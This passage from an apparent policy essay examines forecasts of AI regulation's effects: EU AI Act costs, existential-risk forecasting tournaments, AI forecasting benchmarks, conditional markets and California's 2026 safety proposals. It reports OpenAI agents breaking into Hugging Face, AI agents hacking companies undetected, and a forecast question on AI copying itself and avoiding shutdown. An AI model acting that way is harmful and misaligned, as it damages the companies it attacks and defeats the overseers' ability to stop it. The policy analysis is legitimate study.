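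He made a better argument when he asked why Europe needed a law if companies already did the work. The Commission answered that it could not leave safety and fundamental rights to companies' goodwill. The same question applies to the Code's safety chapter, which largely matches what leading companies already did.

The official estimate of €726 million for 2025 leaves out the cost of having products certified, which would raise it to about €1.5 billion. Even the higher figure excludes the cost of outside lawyers and consultants, and the sales a company loses while it waits for a certificate. At a workshop, experts told the team that its assumed wage of €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists.

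*Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, which the appliedAI Institute for Europe finished in 2026, tested the 10 percent assumption by classifying German AI start-ups under the final Act, using a language model and human reviewers. Of the 559 start-ups it could classify, 142, or 25.4 percent, had at least one high-risk use. The Commission had expected 5 to 15 percent of AI applications to be high-risk. The two figures measure different things, because a start-up counts as high-risk even if only one of its five products is. Start-ups may also differ from the rest of the market. Still, the official assumption now looks low. At 25 percent coverage, the five-year cost would have been about €6 billion, two and a half times the official estimate and a fifth of Mueller's.

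While legislators were still negotiating the EU AI Act, uncertainty about its text made it hard to estimate what share of AI systems would be high-risk. appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) assessed a sample of systems against the draft versions and found that 18 percent were high-risk and another 40 percent were unclear, so the true share could have been anywhere from 18 to 58 percent. Clearer drafting would have narrowed that range much more than better forecasters would have.

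Both sets of figures were wrong as forecasts for 2021 to 2025 because neither side had allowed for delays. Renda and colleagues assumed that the rules would take effect in 2022, but the high-risk duties had not begun by the end of 2025, so the cost of complying with them up to then was close to zero, apart from early preparation. In June 2026 Parliament voted to postpone parts of the Act again, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). Under the provisional agreement behind that vote, stand-alone high-risk systems have until December 2027 and those built into other products until August 2028.

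The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) separately estimated the cost of compliance for general-purpose models. Meeting the European Parliament's draft, which it considered the strictest version, would cost between 0.07 and 1.34 percent of the total investment in a model, or between $70,000 and $1.34 million for a model that cost $100 million. The Future Society, a non-profit group that works on AI governance, called these costs negligible. The direct spending may well be negligible, but a percentage of a model's budget doesn't measure what a developer would lose by releasing the model three months late.

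### Forecasts of catastrophe

A law's benefits depend partly on the size of the risk it is supposed to reduce. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit group that Tetlock helped to found, has made the most thorough attempts to forecast that risk. In 2022 it ran a tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, most of whom specialized in particular threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants made individual forecasts and then discussed them in teams, with prizes for accuracy and for persuasive arguments.

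*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that the median superforecaster gave a 0.38 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3 percent. The study defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the median was about 2 percent among superforecasters and 12 percent among AI experts. The two groups' forecasts hardly converged after months of discussion.

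A law that removed a tenth of the extinction risk would be worth about eight times as much on the experts' figures as on the superforecasters'. In the earlier worked example, a gap of that size was enough to reverse the decision, so a governor could not have settled the matter by averaging the two estimates.

Some of the tournament's short-range forecasts can now be checked. In 2022, superforecasters gave an AI system a 2.3 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. This is a reason to give the superforecasters' reassurance somewhat less weight, although people who misjudge how fast AI will improve can still be right about whether it will kill anyone. Neither group was clearly more accurate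 overall on the other short-range questions.

The institute then tried to find out why people disagree so much. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks the participants read and discussed each other's arguments and looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 percent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent.

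The best question they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the 20-percentage-point gap by only about one point. The participants mostly understood each other's arguments, and few disagreed sharply about what would happen in the next few years. They differed about how the world works over longer periods. The sceptics expected change to be slow and people to respond to warnings, and the worried group did not. The two groups' forecasts were much closer, at 30 and 40 percent, when they were asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes than extinction or collapse.

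These results count against Kohler and Klaus's hope that stating probabilities would narrow the disagreement over SB 1047. The participants in this study stated their probabilities, had weeks to discuss them and had no bill to defend, yet their final estimates still differed by more than a factor of 100.

Forecasts on a narrower question were more useful. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic, deliberate or accidental, that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent a year, or 1.5 percent if AI models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. The estimate for models with those abilities was 0.4 percent if governments also required companies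 that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders and customers, and if developers kept the models closed and protected them well against misuse.

Of the forecasts described here, this one comes closest to predicting the effects of a safety law. Experts predicted that the safeguards would lower the risk by 1.1 percentage points a year. Newsom could not have used this forecast for SB 1047, even if it had existed in time, because the bill did not require DNA sellers to screen orders or developers to keep their models closed. But the forecast shows that experts will answer such a question if asked.

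Most of the experts did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. Further testing for the same study indicated that OpenAI's o3 had already done so in the spring of 2025. The experts misjudged an ability that could already be tested, so their estimates of epidemics that have never happened should carry a wide margin of error.

### How well AI systems forecast

In September 2024, the Center for AI Safety claimed that its FiveThirtyNine bot forecast at a "superhuman" level. Critics soon objected that the bot's searches could turn up articles written after the date of the forecast, and when they tried it on fresh questions, it did worse than the human crowd. Leaks like this can make tests on past events unreliable, so the better benchmarks now use only questions whose answers nobody knows yet.

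The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which grades forecasters by the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. In October 2025, after the institute adjusted for the difficulty of the questions, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. Leading models were already more accurate than the general public.

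At the rate models were improving, the institute expected them to match superforecasters around November 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4.5 in almost every field, so it would be unwise in late 2026 to assume that people still forecast such questions better. For a legislature, speed matters as much as accuracy. A model can answer 500 questions about a bill in a morning and answer them again after every amendment, while a panel of superforecasters takes weeks to assemble.

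### Why this skill may not carry over to laws

ForecastBench consists of questions about things like share prices, conflicts and election results over the coming days or months. Forecasters get quick feedback on such questions, and developers can train models on thousands of past answers. Some effects of a law could be forecast in a similar way. A model could learn from hundreds of earlier laws how often companies move their headquarters, cut investment or withdraw a product, provided that economists have measured those effects as carefully as they did for the GDPR. On these questions, a good forecaster in 2024 could probably have made more accurate predictions than anyone who wrote to Newsom.

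Catastrophes are different because they are rare. Take the biology experts' figures of 1.5 percent a year without safeguards and 0.4 percent with them. The chance of getting through ten years without an epidemic is

without safeguards: 0.985^10 = 86 percent

with safeguards: 0.996^10 = 96 percent

Ten years without a disaster are likely under either figure, so they would provide little evidence about which is right. A forecaster could be wrong by a factor of four throughout a career and never find out. Forecasters are even less likely to learn whether their predictions for 2100 were right, because most of them will have died by then.

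Answering short-term questions well also gives a forecaster no practice at comparing the world with a law to the world without it. Benchmarks leave out such comparisons because only one of the two outcomes can be observed. Researchers might solve this by testing forecasters on laws that took effect in some places and not others, since economists can later estimate the difference the law made. Nobody has yet built a large benchmark of this kind.

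Conditional prediction markets let traders bet on an outcome both if a law passes and if it doesn't. The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that governments should use such markets to choose policies. However, a price conditional on a law's passage reflects why the law passed as well as what it does.

An example with invented numbers shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that alarming evidence about AI will emerge before a governor decides on a bill. The governor has an 80 percent chance of signing if it does and a 10 percent chance if it doesn't. Once signed, the bill cuts the risk of catastrophe by a fifth, whether or not the evidence emerges.

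| | Chance of this and a signature | Chance of this and a veto | Risk with the law | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming evidence | 16% | 4% | 4% | 5% |
| No such evidence | 8% | 72% | 0.8% | 1% |

Traders who know all this and price it correctly will arrive at

P(catastrophe, if he signs) = (16 × 4% + 8 × 0.8%) ÷ 24 = 2.9 percent

P(catastrophe, if he vetoes) = (4 × 5% + 72 × 1%) ÷ 76 = 1.2 percent

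The law lowers the risk, but the market makes it look as if the law more than doubles it. This happens even though the traders have made no mistake. The law is more likely to be signed when there is alarming evidence, so the price given a signature reflects that evidence as well as the law's effect. The same problem affects the Manifold market in which SB 1047 seemed to make an open release of Llama 4 much less likely. If Newsom was more likely to sign after open models had caused a scandal, Meta might have held back after such a scandal even without the bill.

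The error shrinks if trading continues until the moment of decision and the governor knows nothing that the traders don't, because any alarming evidence is then public and has already moved both prices. But governors do have private information, such as briefings and calls from company executives. Making the decision partly by chance would reduce the error more, because the result of a coin toss is unrelated to conditions in the world. Newsom remarked that such a bill can depend on who was last on the phone, which, if taken literally, would make his decision partly random and so easier for a conditional market to handle.

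A state could, for instance, draw lots to decide which companies come under a new reporting duty first. Economists could then compare those companies with the rest to measure compliance costs and delayed releases without a prediction market, at least if the law covered dozens of companies. They could not measure the law's effect on catastrophes this way, because one company's accident can hurt everyone, including the other group's customers.

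## What has changed lawmakers' minds

Even an accurate forecast of SB 1047's effects would have made a difference only if Newsom had acted on it. Researchers have tested in experiments whether officials act on evidence. Newsom is also a useful case, because in 2026 he took up several of the measures he had vetoed in 2024.

### Experiments on officials

The most encouraging evidence comes from two experiments across 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, described in *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira, Rao and colleagues, 2021). In the first, mayors were willing to pay to learn what studies of public programmes had found. They valued studies with larger samples more, and they revised their beliefs when they saw the findings. In the second, the researchers told some mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This made those mayors' municipalities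 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

The mayors were elected executives, and the researchers measured what their governments did, so this is the closest of the experiments to a governor's position. But unlike SB 1047, reminder letters cost little, hardly anyone lobbies against them, and a mayor who dislikes the results can stop sending them. Earlier studies had also measured the letters' effect, whereas nobody had tried SB 1047 anywhere. Even under these easy conditions, the research led only about one municipality in ten to change what it did. A forecast would probably have had less influence on a contested bill, unless the governor was undecided, as Newsom's remark about the last person on the phone suggests he was.

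Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, studied beliefs, not decisions. At World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops, they asked policymakers, development workers and researchers how effective they expected a programme to be, then showed them evaluation results and asked again. Participants responded more strongly to good news than to bad. They also paid too little attention to how uncertain a result was, a bias called variance neglect.

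An example with invented numbers shows what variance neglect could do to a forecast. Suppose a governor expects a bill to drive away 10 percent of start-ups, with a standard deviation (a measure of how unsure he is) of 5 points. A new study puts the figure at 2 percent. If the study is exactly as uncertain as he is, he should settle on the midpoint, 6 percent. If its standard deviation is only half as large, its result deserves four times the weight of his own guess:

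(1 × 10 + 4 × 2) ÷ 5 = 3.6 percent

A governor who ignores how uncertain estimates are would reach about the same figure in both cases. He would also give a lobbyist's rough guess nearly as much weight as a careful forecast, so a better forecast would influence him less than it should.

The workshop participants had no bill to sign and no donors to worry about. Many of them worked on development programmes, so "good news" had a clear meaning for them. It had no clear meaning for Newsom, because a finding that few companies would leave California would have been good for the state but would have removed his best reason for a veto.

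*The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Baekgaard et al., 2019) examined a more contested subject, privatisation. The researchers gave Danish politicians user satisfaction figures for two providers of a service and asked which provider did better. Some politicians saw neutral labels, while others learned that one provider was public and the other private. Across 954 responses, politicians tended to misread figures that contradicted their views on privatisation. The researchers had expected more evidence to correct this, but politicians' existing views influenced their answers more when they received more evidence.

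That result gives little reason to hope that more studies would have settled the argument over SB 1047. The Danish question had a correct answer that anyone could work out from the figures, whereas a forecast about a bill gives a motivated reader much more room to dispute the method. However, privatisation is an old dispute between left and right, while AI regulation divided Democrats in 2024. Lofgren and Wiener had taken firm public positions, so they resembled the Danish politicians more than Newsom did.

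### From the break-in to the November report

Lawmakers weakened SB 53 as it moved through the legislature in 2025. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes this to lobbying by the technology industry. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 did not immediately reverse the state's position. On 10 August, three weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible, a state official was still explaining why SB 53 had not required a report.

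OpenAI asked for a stronger SB 53 after the summer's incidents. Two years earlier it had opposed SB 1047 and argued that Congress should regulate frontier models instead. A company that requests tighter rules for itself is more credible than one that warns against them, but OpenAI may have given up little by asking. It had already disclosed the break-in, and a stricter law would bind its competitors too. Its president, Greg Brockman, was also one of the main funders of Leading the Future, a political fund set up in 2025 to discourage AI regulation. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) puts the initial funding at more than $100 million and names Andreessen Horowitz and Ron Conway, both opponents of SB 1047, as the other main funders.

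In September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could "kill all humans", and former colleagues soon agreed. Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development, and several other industry leaders endorsed the idea. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) describes new commitments from the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. On 17 September Newsom raised the possibility of a special legislative session on AI safety, and the next day he signed an executive order.

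California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws, with advice from national experts. The order asked for advice on a shutoff, outside evaluation and wider incident reporting, but it did not itself require a shutoff, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* points out.

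The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. The table compares the vetoed bill with the order and with the recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | What the September order asked about | What the November report recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | A yearly audit | Evaluators based inside the companies' laboratories | Independent testing during training, development and deployment |
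| Shutdown | Developers able to shut down copies they control | A "kill switch" that outsiders keep testing | Verified shutdown plans; the state can order an immediate shutdown in an emergency |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including models that act on their own | Adding a range of loss-of-control incidents | Wider reporting |
| Safety standards | Companies write their own plans and take reasonable care | Independent verification of companies' safety documents | The state sets minimum standards for all AI companies |
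| AI that develops its own successors | No specific rule | Not listed | The state can cap it |

On most of these points the report goes further than the bill. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have asked a court to stop a dangerous model. Under the report's proposals, state officials could order an emergency shutdown of systems "they deem dangerous", according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Newsom objected in 2024 that SB 1047 applied strict standards to even the basic functions of large systems, but two years later his administration proposed minimum standards for every AI company.

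California may not have enough outside evaluators for this plan. Newsom had only just signed the law under which the state will certify them, and his order gives the agency until May 2027 to publish the application procedure. CCIA predicted a shortage of assessors when it criticized the EU Code, and that prediction would be worth testing in California before the legislature requires evaluation.

The state also sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The lawsuit is weak evidence about Newsom's views, because Californians elect their Attorney General separately. It is more relevant to the predictions about SB 1047, because Li and Lofgren had feared that the bill would expose developers to liability, and the state is now trying to hold a developer liable without it. If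 the suit succeeds, SB 1047 would have added less liability than either side assumed.

### What the state asked about costs and benefits

Under the order, the agency was to assess the "technical feasibility and potential efficacy" of the measures, but not their cost. A governor needs estimates of both efficacy and cost to judge a law.

When it announced the report, the California Governor's office predicted that "the risk of catastrophic events will mount" if government does not strengthen its oversight. This is half of a consequence forecast, because it leaves out how large the risk would be with new laws. On cost, Nick Maduros, head of the Government Operations Agency, called safety and innovation "two sides of the same coin". That may be true of some measures, such as incident reports, but an order to switch off a company's main product would cost the company money.

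A rough calculation shows which forecast would help most here. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shutdown order costs a company and its customers $100 million a day and lasts three days, and that the disaster it is meant to prevent would cost $100 billion. If the shutdown always works, the order is worth giving when the chance of disaster is above

$0.3 billion ÷ $100 billion = 0.3 percent

If the order works only half the time, the break-even chance of disaster doubles to 0.6 percent. Even a fairly low chance of disaster would therefore justify the order, and officials might issue many orders that later look unnecessary. The state would need to estimate how often that happens and how companies would change their investment plans in response. Officials could learn something about both from industries where regulators already have emergency powers, such as aviation and food.

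The proposed cap on recursive self-improvement (AI developing its successors) also depends on a forecast. *Newsom*, on the campaign website AI Special Session, describes the cap as a standby power, for use once automated AI research creates a material risk of catastrophe. It quotes the report as saying "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." The campaigners want a cap now because they expect the danger to become clear too late. This is the evidence dilemma again. The report would wait, much as SB 53 did, but it would also give the state a power to act later, which SB 53 did not.

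### What moved Newsom

Newsom's order gives his own explanation. It cites several cases in which people apparently used AI products to try to make biological weapons, and AI agents that hacked other companies, sometimes undetected for months. It says these revelations led many Americans and some company leaders to call for stricter regulation. It mentions the June 2025 expert report only as background to SB 53 and cites no new study.

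*Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) attributes Newsom's change of course to growing public alarm. The timing supports this explanation, because he signed the order 59 days after OpenAI's admission but less than a week after the industry's leaders endorsed a slowdown. If the break-in alone had persuaded him, he could have asked for recommendations in July. However, a governor may need two months to prepare an order, and the legislature was already working on outside verification.

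The incidents also caused much of the alarm and many of the calls for a slowdown, so crediting only one of the three makes little sense. A more useful question is whether a good forecast could have had the same effect earlier. Newsom received a forecast in 2024, Amodei's warning about serious misuse, and still vetoed the bill. That forecast was vague and came from a company with an interest in the outcome. A precise forecast from a neutral group might have done better, but it would have had to persuade Newsom of something he accepted only after it had begun to happen.

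In 2024 Newsom said he was weighing which risks were "demonstrable". His conduct since then suggests that break-ins at real companies met that standard, while laboratory results alone did not. He did not wait for mass casualties, since nobody had linked the break-in to any deaths. If other governors apply a similar standard, reports of near misses will influence them more than probabilities will, and a law that fails to collect such reports will leave them with little to act on.

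Newsom's view of the economic risk also changed, without much new evidence. In his veto message, he had mentioned the danger of curtailing innovation. In the 2026 order, he repeated the message's count of 32 leading AI companies in California, but said the state's laws prove that innovation and growth are "fully compatible" with regulation. The count can't prove that, because by then SB 53 had been in force for less than nine months, and it lacked the clauses that opponents of SB 1047 had feared most.

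Political interests may explain the change as well as the incidents do. Kuang describes Newsom as a likely candidate for president in 2028. In 2024, some observers thought such a candidate would fear angering technology donors. By October 2026, Hashim and Irwin were reporting that Leading the Future had received no new donations in the previous quarter, that groups favouring AI safety had become a major source of campaign money, and that voters wanted regulation. Newsom was also due to leave office in January 2027, so his successor would have to deal with any loss of jobs or tax revenue. In the earlier worked example, a governor who gave less weight to costs could change his decision without changing any forecasts.

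One financial interest weighed against regulation. Anthropic sold shares to the public at a valuation of $1.3 trillion in the week of the November report, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). California depends heavily on tax from capital gains, so it probably had more to lose from driving AI companies away than in 2024. If concern for the budget had been the main reason for the veto, Newsom should have become more cautious about regulation, but he became less cautious.

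The strongest case for new analysis having influenced lawmakers is the proposed cap on self-improving AI, which was not among the measures listed in September. On 5 November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Hashim and colleagues write that this finding raised fears of an imminent catastrophe to a new high. The estimate was close to the "empirical trajectory analysis" that Newsom had found missing from SB 1047. But Amodei had called for a slowdown in September, and State Senator Josh Becker had announced a bill to regulate the pace of AI development on 20 October, so the idea did not depend on METR's estimate. The estimate also did not address what a cap would achieve.

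On 1 December Newsom announced that he would issue another executive order the following week so that agencies could prepare for AI safety laws before the legislature passed them. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026) reports that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the 85-page November report. A special session would let such laws take effect immediately, but a new legislature was due to be sworn in on 7 December, so the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, was more likely than Newsom to decide whether to call one. Becerra has called the report "a starting point that I will build on" and promised to put independent verification and "real shutdown authority" into law. Anyone forecasting these measures in December 2026 should therefore address the forecast to him.

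### Changes of course without an accident

European lawmakers relaxed the AI Act without an accident to prompt them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which had been due to begin in August 2026. The agreement that Parliament backed in June 2026 gives stand-alone systems 16 more months. Business leaders had spent much of 2025 predicting that the rules would damage Europe's competitiveness. In September 2025 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank who had written a report on competitiveness for the Commission, called for a pause until the drawbacks were better understood.

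The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment of the postponement. It treated the amendments as technical changes that left no real alternatives to compare, and published a less formal staff working document instead. It expected its wider package of digital reforms to save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That figure does not include the harm to people whom a hiring or grading system might treat unfairly during the extra 16 months. Assessing the postponement would have been much easier than assessing SB 1047, because the Commission already had its 2021 cost study and could have updated that study's doubtful assumption that only 10 percent of AI systems are high-risk.

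Even here, the predictions of economic harm may have mattered less than they seem to. The 46 chief executives who wrote to the Commission in July 2025 gave the same economic reasons for pausing the rules on general-purpose models and those on high-risk systems, but they got a pause only for high-risk systems. The Commission published the Code a week after their letter, so providers of general-purpose models had detailed guidance, whereas Europe's standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies needed for high-risk systems. The standards were already late, with no forecast needed to show it, and the Commission gave this as a main reason for the pause.

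In the United States, a prediction of economic harm failed to persuade the Senate in 2025. A budget bill passed by the House of Representatives would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters predicted that differing state laws would slow American companies down and help China, much as OpenAI had argued against SB 1047. MeriTalk SLG reported that the moratorium would have affected many existing Californian laws, including those against AI-generated child pornography and robocall scams that target the elderly. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill, after Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, abandoned a compromise she had negotiated, objecting that it would still leave children and artists unprotected. Governors and attorneys general from both parties had also opposed the moratorium. The opponents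 could name the laws that states would lose, so their case did not rest on any forecast about frontier models.
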